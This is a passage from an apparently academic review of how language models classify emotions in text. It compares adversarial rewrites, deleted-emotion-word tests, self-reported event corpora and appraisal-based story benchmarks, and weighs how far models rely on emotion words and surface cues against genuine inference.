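| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| OPT-IML, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Scores on CancerEmo fell similarly, from 0.73 to 0.09 for BERT, from 0.80 to 0.14 for OPT-IML and from 0.73 to 0.16 for ChatGPT. Automatic paraphrasing lowered scores much less. After machine translation of the GoEmotions texts into German and back, BERT still scored 0.55 and ChatGPT 0.59. The models can therefore cope with some rewording, but the translations also kept many of the original emotion words.

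Using rewritten texts in training or in prompts helped a little. Annotators rewrote 500 training texts, and Sosea and Caragea added training that pushed BERT to give similar predictions for all versions of each text. BERT's F1 after four rounds rose from 0.05 to 0.08 on GoEmotions and from 0.09 to 0.15 on CancerEmo. OPT-IML's rose from 0.15 to 0.19 on GoEmotions and from 0.17 to 0.20 on CancerEmo when its prompt examples came with rewritten versions. BERT's gain on GoEmotions is about as large as the variation between its training runs, although Sosea and Caragea call the extra training "extremely effective". No model scored above 0.20 on either collection after four rounds.

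### How much of the collapse comes from the method?

BERT's low accuracy on the rewritten texts is mostly a product of the procedure. Students stopped rewriting a text when BERT got it wrong or when they had used up their four attempts. On GoEmotions, they failed to fool BERT on only 93 texts, so it was right on about 3% of the 3,067. On CancerEmo, it was right on about 61 of 2,254, also 3%, though random guessing among that collection's eight emotions would be right 12.5% of the time. A model that had only lost its cues should do no worse than guessing, so a score this far below chance is a sign that the procedure selected texts BERT got wrong.

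The first round gives a fairer estimate because it includes every text that BERT had classified correctly, whether or not the rewrite made it fail. A single rewrite made BERT fail on 523 of the 1,745 GoEmotions texts (30%) and 498 of the 1,603 CancerEmo texts (31%). ChatGPT's F1 on GoEmotions fell by 0.08. These losses are substantial but far smaller than those after four rounds.

The procedure kept rewrites that BERT failed on, which did not guarantee that ChatGPT and OPT-IML would fail too. They may have failed because they depend on much the same words as BERT, or because some rewrites no longer convey the labelled emotion. If a student accidentally removed the sadness from a post, BERT would probably stop answering "sadness", and the procedure would count this as a success. For example, the first rewrite of the relapse post drops the remark about seeing no point, perhaps the clearest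 sign of despair in the original. By the fourth rewrite, sadness is still a reasonable answer, but one could also argue for anger or disgust.

Sosea and Caragea checked for this problem by having other annotators verify that original and rewrite matched in meaning and emotion in 175 examples from each collection. Their judgements agreed well with the students' (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). But confirming that two texts express the same emotion is easier than naming the emotion from the rewrite alone, which is what the models had to do. Nobody measured how well people do that, so it is unclear how far below human performance ChatGPT's 0.17 is.

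The final test sets also contain emotion words. On average, the fourth rewrites still contained about 0.33 words that EmoLex links to the correct emotion, and misleading texts were almost as common among them as explicit ones. Some errors may therefore come from words that suggest the wrong emotion rather than from missing emotion words. Tests that delete only the emotion word change less of the text, so their results are easier to interpret.

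The 1,322 GoEmotions texts that BERT got wrong from the start appear unchanged in every column of the table, so they can't explain why scores fell. But some of them may be ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which would lower every model's scores, including the final ones.

### What newer models add

OPT-IML and the ChatGPT of this study are well behind current models, and newer models have been evaluated on other tests. Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, compared zero-shot systems with fine-tuned classifiers at labeling social-media texts as joy, sadness, anger or fear, using ten collections in five languages. The three best zero-shot systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, scored on average about one F1 point (0.01) below a classifier fine-tuned on the same collection, though the data could not rule out a gap of four or five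 points. The same three systems beat classifiers fine-tuned on a different collection by 8 to 15 points.

This suggests that much of what a fine-tuned classifier learns is specific to the collection it was trained on. Fine-tuning won by a wide margin only on GoEmotions, the largest of the ten collections. The classifiers may have learned GoEmotions' typical words, its raters' habits or both. The results are weaker evidence of how GPT-6 Luna reaches its answers, since ordinary social-media texts contain emotion words it can use.

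Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, looked more directly for dependence on emotion words. They had four zero-shot models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments 40 times. For each emotion, they compared how often a model chose it with the share of human raters who did. The correlation across comments ranged from 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, depending on the model, but only from 0.10 to 0.15 for approval and 0.05 to 0.18 for realization.

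To explain the difference, Inoshita and colleagues scored how openly people express each emotion. The score averages two measures: the share of an emotion's comments that contain an EmoLex word for it, and how close the comments are in meaning to the emotion's name, as measured by a separate language model. Models tended to agree with people more on emotions with higher scores (correlation 0.51). The researchers conclude that models can rely on "surface-level pattern matching" for openly expressed emotions and miss those that require inference.

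The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The share of comments with EmoLex words had a correlation of only 0.28 by itself, which was not statistically significant, although EmoLex covers only eight emotions and is a crude measure for 28 categories. Human disagreement could also produce the pattern. Demszky and colleagues found that raters tended to agree most about emotions with obvious markers. Any model would match human labels more easily on those emotions, however it reached its answers.

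*Chiaroscuro for Emotions (2026)* provides a human comparison, though on different texts. Its test asks for the emotions of two people in the same sentence, one pleasant and one unpleasant. For each person, the model chooses from five emotions that are all pleasant or all unpleasant, as appropriate, so recognising that an event is good or bad doesn't help. GPT-5.5 had a macro F1 of 0.673, and Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, scored almost the same (0.663). The two human annotators scored 0.930. Their score is probably too high, because the correct labels came from settling the same annotators' disagreements, but the gap is still wide.

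Hidden emotions also remain difficult for newer models, especially in English. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, no model scored above 38.33 on them in English. GPT-5 scored 31.94, about 26 points below its score in Chinese. Missing emotion words are unlikely to explain the gap between the languages, since the feelings are hidden in both.

### Which words influence the answer?

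When a student rewrites a whole sentence, it is hard to tell which change affected the classifier. An older study, *Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion* (Singh, Caragea and Li, 2023), tried to identify the influential words in unchanged posts. Its dataset, EmoTrigger, contains 900 social-media posts from GoEmotions, CancerEmo and HurricaneEmo (tweets about three hurricanes). Three linguistics students highlighted the words in each post that describe what triggered the emotion, usually an event or a concrete thing. In "We were really blessed with very good doctors", the trigger is "very good doctors". The students agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement).

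The researchers wanted to know whether the words that matter most to a model are these triggers, emotion words or something else. They took emotion words from EmoLex and used the program TopicRank to extract keyphrases, the phrases that best represent a text's main topics.

For EmoBERTa, a fine-tuned classifier, they measured each word's importance with SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. Suppose that someone writes "Furious. Tom lied." and that a classifier scores the text for anger with various words hidden. The scores below are invented, and they ignore "Tom" for simplicity:

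| Words visible | Score for anger |
|---|---|
| Neither word | 0.10 |
| "lied" only | 0.40 |
| "furious" only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.90 |

A word's SHAP value is the average rise in the score when the word is added, taken over every order in which the words could be added. "Furious" raises the score by 0.70 if it comes first and by 0.50 if it comes after "lied", so its SHAP value is 0.60. "Lied" raises it by 0.30 if it comes first and by 0.10 if it comes after "furious", so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.80, the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90. A text of 12 words has about 479 million possible orders, so programs estimate the values from a sample of them.

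A SHAP value shows how much the output depends on a word, but not why. "Lied" could have its value of 0.20 because the word often appears in angry texts, or because the classifier in some sense represents that Tom has wronged the writer.

For three prompted models, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca, the researchers used a different method and asked the model to list the words that were most important for detecting the emotion. They then measured how well each model's important words, by either method, matched the keyphrases and the EmoLex words. The table gives correlations for three of the four models on two of the collections:

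| Model and source of its important words | HurricaneEmo: keyphrases | HurricaneEmo: EmoLex | GoEmotions: keyphrases | GoEmotions: EmoLex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBERTa, SHAP values | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4, its own list | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Llama 2, its own list | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.31 |

In every collection, each model's important words matched keyphrases better than EmoLex words. They matched triggers poorly, except for GPT-4. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap with triggers was about 0.2 for EmoBERTa's important words and 0.65 to 0.68 for the words GPT-4 listed.

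Matching emotion words can't fully explain these results, because EmoBERTa seems to have used topic words as well. One post is about a woman with a spot on her lung and another on her liver that is thought to be cancer. EmoBERTa's most important words for this post were "spot", "liver", "lung" and "cancer". None of these names an emotion, but a classifier trained on a cancer forum can learn that such words go with fear. It could then label a post correctly without using an emotion word or working out what the news means to anyone.

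This shortcut is similar to situation association but cruder, because it relies on a topic instead of a type of event. Keeman blocked it by spreading each emotion over several kinds of situation.

The comparison with keyphrases has weaknesses. In a short post, the keyphrases may include most of the meaningful words, so a high correlation is easy to achieve. They can also include emotional language, such as "old, ugly, fat, stupid" in one post, which reveals the writer's contempt about as clearly as an emotion word would. EmoLex words also matched quite well on GoEmotions, where the comments have no common topic. EmoBERTa was a weak classifier, with an F1 between 0.34 and 0.48, and a better one may rely on different words.

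GPT-4's list is weaker evidence than SHAP values, because the list is generated text and nothing in the procedure ties it to the computation behind the label. People have written many explanations of why a text sounds angry or sad, so a language model can produce a plausible list no matter what determined its label.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The prompt contained example answers showing the kind of word to list, such as "really blessed" for the post about the doctors. When Singh and colleagues left the examples out, the overlap between GPT-4's words and the triggers fell to about 0.5. GPT-4 also named triggers for emotions it had misidentified, and it sometimes chose different words when told the correct emotion. A stronger check would be to remove the listed words from the post and see whether GPT-4's answer changed.

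## Can a model recover an emotion when the word for it has been deleted?

One direct way to find out whether a model needs an emotion word is to delete the word and ask for the emotion anyway. Take another invented sentence about Ines:

> Ines was furious with Tom because he lied to their manager.

Researchers mask an emotion word such as "furious" by replacing it with a blank, then have the model name the feeling. A model that relied on that word now has to use the rest of the text. Masking leaves the other words as the writer wrote them, so it avoids the accidental changes in meaning that students may sometimes have made when they rewrote texts for Sosea and Caragea.

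The blank still leaves clues behind. One is the writer's other wording, here "lied". Another is the sentence frame, the grammatical pattern around the blank. People are furious *with* someone but afraid *of* someone, so "with" makes fear unlikely before the reader has even reached the lie. These invented examples show how much a frame can reveal:

| Text with a blank | Likely word | Clue |
|---|---|---|
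| Ines was ___ of Tom. | afraid | The preposition "of" |
| The staff kitchen smells ___. | disgusting | The blank needs a word that describes a thing, not a person |
| Why am I not ___ that Tom lied? | surprised | A stock phrase |
| Ines is un___ because Tom lied. | happy | The prefix "un" |

Anyone who knows English usage can fill these blanks without thinking about how Ines feels, and language models learn usage by predicting words. In the last row, the missing word names the opposite of her feeling. A correct answer on a deleted-word test therefore shows that the model did not get the emotion from the deleted word. The model could still have used the frame, the topic, another emotional word, the usual emotion for that kind of event, or what the person wanted.

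### The 2018 competition

Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues (2018) describe the best-known test of this kind, a competition called the Implicit Emotion Shared Task (*IEST*). They suspected that most emotion classifiers rely on emotion words whenever a text contains them, and wanted to force systems to infer the emotion from its cause. They collected tweets in which an emotion word comes directly before "that", "because" or "when", since the cause of the feeling usually follows. One example, with the emotion word removed, is "It's ___ when you feel like you are invisible to others."

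The word list covered six emotions. Anger, for instance, had "angry" and "furious", and disgust had "disgusted" and "disgusting". The organisers discarded tweets with more than one emotion word, masked the emotion word in the rest and asked teams to predict which of the six emotions it belonged to. They gave the teams 153,383 tweets for training and kept 28,757 for the test. The six emotions were about equally common, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

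Thirty teams entered. As a baseline, the organisers trained a simple classifier that used only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each tweet. It had a macro F1 of 0.60, and 19 entries beat it. The best, from the company Amobee, scored 0.71.

Amobee's system shows how close the task is to ordinary word prediction. Rozental, Fleischer and Kelrich (*Amobee at IEST 2018*, 2018) trained a transformer language model on tweets, five billion of them according to the organisers, and used it to estimate how likely each emotion's words were to fill the blank. They combined these estimates with the output of several other models.

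The organisers also asked people on a crowdsourcing platform to guess the emotion for 900 of the tweets, with at least three people per tweet and 3,619 guesses in all. Their macro F1 was only 0.45. Participants could also name other emotions that might fit, and the correct one was among the top two in 57% of cases.

### Why did the systems beat people?

The results for each emotion suggest that the systems of 2018 outscored people for some reason other than being better at inferring feelings. The table gives the share of tweets with each emotion that people and Amobee's system got right. The comparison is approximate because the people saw only the 900 tweets, while the system's figures are for the full test set.

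| Emotion of the deleted word | People | Amobee's system |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 77% | 82% |
| Sadness | 59% | 68% |
| Anger | 57% | 66% |
| Fear | 42% | 73% |
| Surprise | 34% | 70% |
| Disgust | 15% | 70% |

People came within nine points of the system on joy, sadness and anger, but did far worse on the other three emotions, especially disgust. When the deleted word was a disgust word, they guessed anger more than twice as often as disgust. Anger was often a sensible guess. For example, one writer was ignored twice while trying to buy a coffee before a train and "left ___", and the correct label is disgust. The label depends on which word the writer chose, and people on Twitter use "disgusted" for many kinds of displeasure. A system can learn this habit from some 25,000 disgust tweets, whereas the human participants had only brief feedback on a small set of tweets whose answers one of the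 organisers had decided beforehand.

In some tweets, the label contradicts the feeling because the organisers did not check for a space before the emotion word. "Unhappy" could become "un" followed by a blank, with joy as the correct answer. Every system answered joy for "maybe im so un___ because i never see the sunlight?", and a reader who understood the writer and answered sadness would be marked wrong.

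Klinger and colleagues suggest that the systems picked up subtle regularities that people don't use, such as the small grammatical words next to the blank. Their results for the three linking words fit this idea. People did best on tweets with "because" (51% correct) and worst on those with "that" (41%). The baseline showed the reverse pattern on the same 900 tweets, with 50% on "because" and 60% on "that". "Because" always introduces a reason, which helps someone thinking about causes but may help a program that counts words much less.

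Averaged over the three linking words, the baseline was right on about 54% of the 900 tweets and people on 47%, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.71 and 0.45. The human figure also counts every guess separately, and taking the majority answer for each tweet might have raised it. But even a small lead is informative, because the baseline only learns which words go with which emotions and cannot combine what someone wanted with what happened. The organisers point to "hungry" for anger, "underwear" for disgust and "leaving" for sadness. When such a program matches or beats people, the most likely reason is that knowing how people write tweets raises scores on the test.

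A few of the tweets seem to require the reader to guess what someone wanted. In one, a stepmother gets "so ___" when she comes home and sees that "the boys" have not gone to Austin with the writer. The organisers note that an unmet expectation might make her angry or sad, but that she is probably happy because the boys are at home. The overall score doesn't show how the systems did on tweets like this, because it also includes tweets that can be solved with a stock phrase.

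### A wider vocabulary and longer texts

In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) made the deleted-word test harder by using texts much longer than tweets and allowing any emotion word as the answer instead of one of six categories. Their dataset, EXPRESS, contains about 33,700 Reddit posts that average 259 words, and 251 different emotion words occur as answers.

EXPRESS draws on Reddit posts that contain at least one of 271 emotion words. A set of rules finds places where writers describe their own feelings, through patterns such as "I feel" or "I am" followed by an emotion word, and masks that word. The rules leave emotion words in other positions alone, so the texts can still contain emotional keywords. In one post about getting a role in a film, the masked word is "afraid", but the writer goes on to say "now am scared cause the director doesn't know" about their lack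 of acting experience. A model can fill this blank by finding a synonym for "scared".

Shu and colleagues tested 14 language models and scored their answers in three ways. Four of the models were masked language models, which learn by filling in blanks. The largest of the others was GPT-4o, a prompted model released in 2024 that is now well behind the best.

The strictest score counts an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the writer's word. This is harsh, since a model gets no credit for answering "grateful" when the writer wrote "thankful". It also gets none for answering "angry" when the writer wrote "furious", although the 2018 competition would have counted both words as anger.

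The second score uses EmoLex, which has ten yes-or-no entries for each word, recording whether people associate it with each of eight basic emotions and with positive and negative sentiment. An answer counts as correct only if all ten entries match those of the writer's word. "Angry" and "furious" have identical entries, so either is accepted for the other. If EmoLex linked the writer's word to sadness, anger and negative sentiment, but the model's word only to sadness and negative sentiment, the answer would be wrong. The third score, an F1 over the ten entries, gives partial credit in such cases.

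These are the results for some of the models with zero-shot prompting, or with simple blank-filling for RoBERTa:

| Model | Exact word | All ten entries match | Partial credit (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 0.318 | 0.369 | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.313 | 0.388 | 0.711 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.268 | 0.341 | 0.667 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.264 | 0.338 | 0.675 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.217 | 0.285 | 0.629 |
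| Flan-T5-large | 0.051 | 0.097 | 0.434 |

No model reached 0.4 on either accuracy measure. Scoring by basic emotion instead of exact word raised accuracy by only about 0.06 on average, so most errors were not just synonym swaps. Scores with partial credit look better because even randomly generated entries would get 0.322.

RoBERTa-base, with about 125 million weights, is far smaller than the large prompted models, yet it produced the writer's exact word as often as GPT-4o. The researchers attribute this to RoBERTa's training, which taught it to fill in blanks. GPT-4o scored higher on the two measures that compare emotions, especially the one that gives partial credit, so it seems to have come closer to the feeling when it missed the word. The exact-word score therefore largely measures how well a model predicts the vocabulary of Reddit users.

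The best prompted models overused "anxious", "frustrated", "overwhelmed" and "grateful", while the writers more often chose plain words such as "happy", "scared", "sad" and "tired". The models also tended to weaken strong feelings, for example by answering "afraid" when the writer had used "terrified".

Three further results show what did and did not help:

- Giving GPT-4o four similar posts with their answers raised its exact-word accuracy from 0.313 to 0.364. Examples like these teach a model how Reddit users describe their feelings, as well as which feelings go with which situations.
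- Telling the models to "think step by step" did not improve GPT-4o's scores (0.310 for exact words) and made most of the other models significantly worse.
- In a sample of 1,000 posts, GPT-4o did no better with the full text, about 1,350 words on average, than with a shorter segment around the blank (0.346 and 0.348).

If GPT-4o's main difficulty had been working out the writer's situation, more context and more deliberation would probably have helped. But the segments may already have contained everything relevant, and a generic instruction to think step by step is a weak test of reasoning, particularly for models not trained to reason at length before answering.

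The researchers also checked whether the answers that the test counts as errors were worse than the writers' own words. They took 213 posts on which GPT-4o, prompted with similar examples, had chosen a word with different basic emotions from the writer's. Three emotion experts compared the two words without knowing which was which. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the writer's for 89, and found the two equally good for 5. They reached no majority for the other 22. The experts therefore judged GPT-4o's word at least as good as the writer's in nearly half of these cases.

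That doesn't mean GPT-4o knew how the writers felt, since the writers are the better authority on their own feelings. The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.21). When they chose the writer's word, they most often said it fit other terms in the post, whereas they tended to praise GPT-4o's words for being specific and matching definitions of the emotion. Many blanks evidently allow several reasonable answers, and scoring against one word marks a reasonable alternative wrong just as it does a misreading.

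### Asking the person who felt it

In the tweets and in EXPRESS, the label comes from the deleted word, so testing for emotion also tests word choice. The crowd-enVENT corpus avoids this problem because its label comes from outside the text. Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2023), in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories*, asked people to recall a real event in which they had felt a particular emotion and to complete a sentence such as "I felt anger when/because…". In total, 2,379 English speakers wrote 6,600 descriptions covering 12 emotions and a "no emotion" category.

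The writers also rated 21 statements about how they appraised the event, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"). One was "I expected the event to have important consequences for me", and others covered suddenness, pleasantness, responsibility and control. Because the corpus records each writer's evaluation of the event as well as the emotion, it is useful for research on inferring emotions from appraisals.

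The researchers noticed that many people were describing the same few events, such as loss and illness for sadness, or births and exam passes for joy. A model could do well on such texts just by associating situations with emotions. The researchers therefore gave later participants a list of off-limits topics for each emotion. Writers describing sadness could no longer use a death, an illness, a lost job or a failed exam. This makes the usual pairings of event and emotion less common, but doesn't remove them.

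In a second phase, other people read some of the texts and tried to work out the writer's emotion and appraisals. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings (2025)*, which reuses the corpus, reports that five people read each of 1,200 texts in this phase.

Troiano and colleagues argue that readers' guesses need checking against the writer's own label. They cite an older study by the psychologist Paul Ekman in which Japanese and American observers judged emotions from faces. The observers' accuracy was 0.79 and 0.86 when measured within each group, but 0.57 and 0.62 when measured against what the people in the pictures had felt. Chance was 0.50.

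Troiano and colleagues report that text classifiers and human readers recovered the emotions and appraisals of crowd-enVENT's writers about equally well. Unlike the 2018 competition, this gives no sign that the classifiers had found a shortcut unavailable to people, although equal scores could still come from different methods. They also found that models classified emotions better when they used appraisals together with the text. *Where are We in Event-centric Emotion Analysis?* (2023) reports that an earlier attempt by Hofmann and colleagues, on a much smaller set of event descriptions, had not achieved this improvement.

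Some appraisals are much easier to recover from a text than others. When three trained annotators judged the smaller set, their agreement (kappa) was 0.89 on whether the event was pleasant, but only 0.31 on how certain the writer had been about what was happening. In a follow-up, annotators agreed substantially more about appraisals when they knew the writer's emotion. A reader who sees the emotion word can infer appraisals from it, so whether the word is visible affects appraisal judgements as well as emotion labels.

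### Does crowd-enVENT contain emotion words?

The opening words of the prompt, "I felt anger because", already name the emotion, so writers have little need to name it again. But they may still add something like "my brother's remarks made me furious". To test whether a model can recognize the emotion without such words, researchers have to leave out the opening words and also mask any emotion words in the description.

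*The BamNLP Emotion Hub* (Klinger, 2026) does use a masked version of crowd-enVENT. The Hub is a website that collects 48 emotion datasets and models trained and tested on them. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, reached a macro F1 of 0.59 after Klinger fine-tuned it on the masked texts. This score covers the categories the Hub uses for all its datasets, which merge shame with guilt and have no label for pride, relief or boredom.

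The same type of model scored 0.75 to 0.76 on two other collections of self-reported events, ISEAR and EmpatheticDialogues. Masking may not explain the difference, because the collections also differ in their emotions and topics. The list of off-limits topics may have made crowd-enVENT harder. Measuring the effect of masking would require testing the same model on the same texts with and without the emotion words.

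XLM-RoBERTa is an old design, so its score is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026. Klinger also prompted newer open models without fine-tuning them. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.65 on anger, fear, joy and sadness over 39 test sets, slightly above the 0.63 of the models fine-tuned on each dataset. But this average combines texts with and without masked words, so we can't tell from it how much Llama depends on those words.

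Even a description with every emotion word masked contains strong cues. Troiano and colleagues compare "the tyrant passed away" with "my dog passed away". Neither sentence has an emotion word and both report a death, but most readers will infer relief from the first and sadness from the second. A model could give the same answers by associating each situation with an emotion.

Several studies of models' internal activations use crowd-enVENT. Any that use the unmasked descriptions are open to Keeman's objection that a probe may have detected the word "furious" rather than the anger.

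## Can models infer a character's emotion from goals, expectations and outcomes?

Even with a word masked, a real post may reveal the emotion in ways the researchers did not plan. To avoid this, some researchers write the stories themselves, choosing what a character wants, what the character expects and what happens. They then change one of these facts at a time and check whether the model's answer changes.

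### Stories about broken promises

Yeo and Jaidka wrote short texts based on the *Golden Balls* game, which Houlihan and colleagues had used to study people. John and Bill promise each other to split $10,000, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal. Two other settings have the same structure. In one, the heads of two rival firms agree to share a $10 million venture, and either may compete instead. In the other, Kelvin and Brenda agree to commit to their relationship, and either may "ghost" the other.

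Three facts vary in each setting, shown here for John and Bill:

- **Outcome:** both keep the promise, both break it, or only one of them does (four combinations).
- **Fairness:** John thinks the outcome is fair, he thinks it is unfair, or the story leaves this out.
- **Accountability:** John holds himself, Bill or both of them responsible, or the story leaves this out.

That makes 48 versions of each setting. Three settings and three wordings of each version give 432 stories. For each story, a model chose which of six emotions John most likely felt: happiness, pride, relief, anger, disappointment or regret. It then rated the strength of each emotion on a three-point scale. The correct choice was the emotion that appraisal theory assigns to the situation.

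Gemma 7B chose the correct emotion 57.9% of the time, OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6%, Mistral 7B 54.0% and Llama 3.1 8B 52.0%. Random guessing among the six emotions would give 16.7%. Three of the emotions are pleasant and three unpleasant, so guessing based only on whether things went well or badly for John would be right about a third of the time. All four models did better than that. They date from 2024 and early 2025 and are now far behind the best models.

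The anger ratings gave further clues to how the models might be reaching their answers. Ratings tended to be higher when John had kept the promise and Bill had broken it, as one would expect. But some models, most clearly Gemma, rated John's anger high whenever a story stated that he thought the outcome was unfair, whatever the two men had done. Accountability made little difference, although the researchers had expected a betrayed John to be angriest when he held Bill responsible.

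Yeo and Jaidka interpret this as System 1 processing, which is fast and automatic. On their account, the models habitually link unfairness with anger without considering the rest of the story. System 2 processing would combine information about the outcome, fairness and blame.

### Does "unfair" work like an emotion word?

The sentence "John thinks that the outcome is unfair" removes much of the need to infer John's emotion, because a model can associate "unfair" with "angry" much as it associates "furious" with "angry". A high anger rating for these stories may therefore reflect a surface cue that the researchers included.

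It is also unclear whether following this cue is a mistake. If John thinks Bill has treated him unfairly, appraisal theory predicts that he will be angry, even if an outsider can't see why. The design combines every outcome with every judgement, so in some stories John breaks his promise, takes the whole $10,000 and thinks the outcome is unfair. Even then, a reader could reasonably take his opinion at face value and call him angry. Yeo and Jaidka did not test the stories on people, so we don't know whether people would respond differently from Gemma.

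The statistics only partly fit the System 1 reading. For most emotions, the effect of stated fairness on the ratings depended significantly on the outcome, so the models were combining the two to some extent. The researchers give more weight to a test of outcome, fairness and accountability together, which found no significant effect. That result suggests that accountability had little influence on how outcome and fairness combined, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the outcome.

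Accountability may have mattered little because the rating scale had only three points. If a model already rates a betrayed John "very angry", the top rating, blaming Bill can't raise it. But later evidence suggests that the weakness with accountability is partly real. Sun and colleagues found that six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the most trouble with accountability, control and certainty when inferring how people had appraised real events in their lives.

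The best evidence in this design would come from the 144 stories that leave fairness out, because in those a model has to infer whether John would feel cheated. Yeo and Jaidka don't report accuracy separately for these stories, only for all 432 together.

They also tested whether the models could infer the outcome from the emotion, using 150 shorter stories that name John's emotion but leave out what happened. For anger, disappointment and regret alike, the models mostly chose the outcome in which John had kept the promise and Bill had broken it. They rarely chose the one in which both had broken it, although John gets nothing in either case. The researchers conclude that the models confuse similar emotions.

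Another explanation is that the models chose a good answer each time. According to the researchers' table of theoretical predictions, a betrayed player may feel anger, disappointment or regret, so betrayal is an acceptable answer for all three. Someone reasoning with Bayes' rule could consistently pick it as the most likely. To show confusion, the researchers would need emotions that point to different outcomes. The models did rate the emotions differently on whether John had got what he wanted, and o3-mini's ratings for joy and anger were two points apart. But Llama's ratings of who was responsible did not differ significantly between the six emotions.

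### One story in eight versions

Gandhi and colleagues avoid most of the problem with "unfair" because their stories never state whether an outcome suits the character. The reader has to compare what the character wants with what happens.

They started with a causal template, a small diagram in which an outcome and two appraisals lead to an emotion. A language model then wrote the sentences to fill it. In the story about Amy's college applications, it wrote two possible goals (she wants the state college or the private one), two beliefs about control (she can influence the decision, or it is mostly random) and two outcomes (one college accepts her and the other rejects her). Combining them gives eight versions, and the researchers assigned an emotion to each from theory:

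| Amy wants | Amy thinks admission is | Only the state college accepts her | Only the private college accepts her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state college | Something she can influence | Joyful | Frustrated |
| The state college | Mostly random | Grateful | Disappointed |
| The private college | Something she can influence | Frustrated | Joyful |
| The private college | Mostly random | Disappointed | Grateful |

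No single sentence determines the emotion. The sentence saying that the state college accepted Amy appears with all four emotions, so a model that has only learned that acceptance makes people happy will often be wrong. The language model that wrote the sentences didn't have to infer any feelings, because the researchers combined the sentences and assigned the emotions afterwards.

Each version has four questions, which ask the reader to infer the emotion, the goal, the belief about control or the outcome from the other three facts. For example, if Amy was joyful, thought that she could influence the decision and got into the state college, which college did she want? The 20 background stories, with eight versions each and four questions per version, make 640 items. Ten of the stories vary goals and control, and the other ten vary safety and expectedness. The researchers then repeated all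 the items with a picture of the character's face, for a total of 1,280. The pictures raised the models' agreement with people on the emotion questions by about nine points, but a face that shows the emotion turns the question partly into recognition, so the text items test reasoning better.

The researchers recruited 567 people, and about 20 of them answered each question. To measure agreement, they compared each person's answer with the majority answer of everyone else, then averaged the results. The table compares this with some of the results for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the text items:

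| Inferring | Stories vary | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Goals and control | 64.0% | Claude 62.3% |
| Goal | Goals and control | 86.1% | GPT-4 88.6% |
| Control | Goals and control | 72.8% | Claude 86.8% |
| Outcome | Goals and control | 91.7% | GPT-4 80.9% |
| Outcome | Safety and expectedness | 76.1% | GPT-4 90.4% |
| Safety | Safety and expectedness | 70.3% | Claude 60.9% |

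Chance is 25% for emotions and 50% for the rest. The measure treats the most popular answer as correct, so a model that scores above the people gave that answer more often than a typical participant did. This doesn't mean that the model understands Amy better than they do.

The emotion scores are less impressive when compared with a partial solution. In Amy's story, two of the four emotions are pleasant and two unpleasant, so someone who works out only whether she got what she wanted, then guesses between the two that fit, would be right half the time. People (64.0%) and Claude (62.3%) both scored closer to this level than to perfect agreement. The task therefore mainly tests whether a reader can combine a goal with an outcome. People often disagreed about finer choices, such as between "frustrated" and "disappointed".

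The combining step is also fairly easy here. The text names the college that Amy wants and the one that accepts her, so a model can compare the names and apply the rule that people are pleased when they get what they want. This is a simple form of appraisal-based inference, and success at it doesn't show that a model could work out an unstated goal, such as what a person might hope to gain from the night shift.

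An older test of GPT-4 required knowledge that the story left out. *What's Next in Affective Modeling?* (Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella, 2023) used Quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books, in which catching the golden snitch earns 150 points and ends the match. A catch is normally good news, but a team that is 160 points behind still loses. GPT-4 correctly predicted that Robert, who supports such a team, would be disappointed when it made the catch.

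GPT-4 did worse in the other direction, when it was given Robert's emotion and asked which team he supports. It answered 22 of 30 Quidditch questions correctly, and four of its eight errors were about this catch. When asked how many points the snitch is worth, it answered correctly and then corrected all its earlier mistakes. It therefore knew the rule but had not applied it, which is consistent with its first answers relying on the usual meaning of a catch. The test is more useful as an illustration than as a measure of ability, because it had few questions and the researchers themselves judged the predicted emotions.

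### Whose answer counts as correct?

The two main studies define a correct answer differently. Yeo and Jaidka use labels derived from appraisal theory. Gandhi and colleagues also began with such labels, but after collecting people's answers they switched to the answer most participants chose. They did so because, in the stories about safety and expectedness, participants agreed with each other 69.38% of the time but with the theory's labels only 41.49% of the time.

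The choice of labels can greatly change a model's score. A model that always gave the same answer as most people would score 100% against the human-majority labels but about 41% against the theory-derived labels. The lower score alone could make it seem hardly able to reason about emotions, although no model could be better at predicting what people say. Similarly, some of the errors behind the 52 to 58% that Yeo and Jaidka found may be answers that most people would give.

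Theory and ordinary judgement can disagree about relief. Gandhi and colleagues assigned "relieved" to someone who expected an outcome to be safe and was right, and "surprised" to someone who did not expect it to be safe. Many people would probably say that the second person is the relieved one. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*, by Bommana, Saim and Jiang, also starts from appraisal theory but uses a nearly opposite definition, in which a relief scene must contain a threat that the person then escapes.

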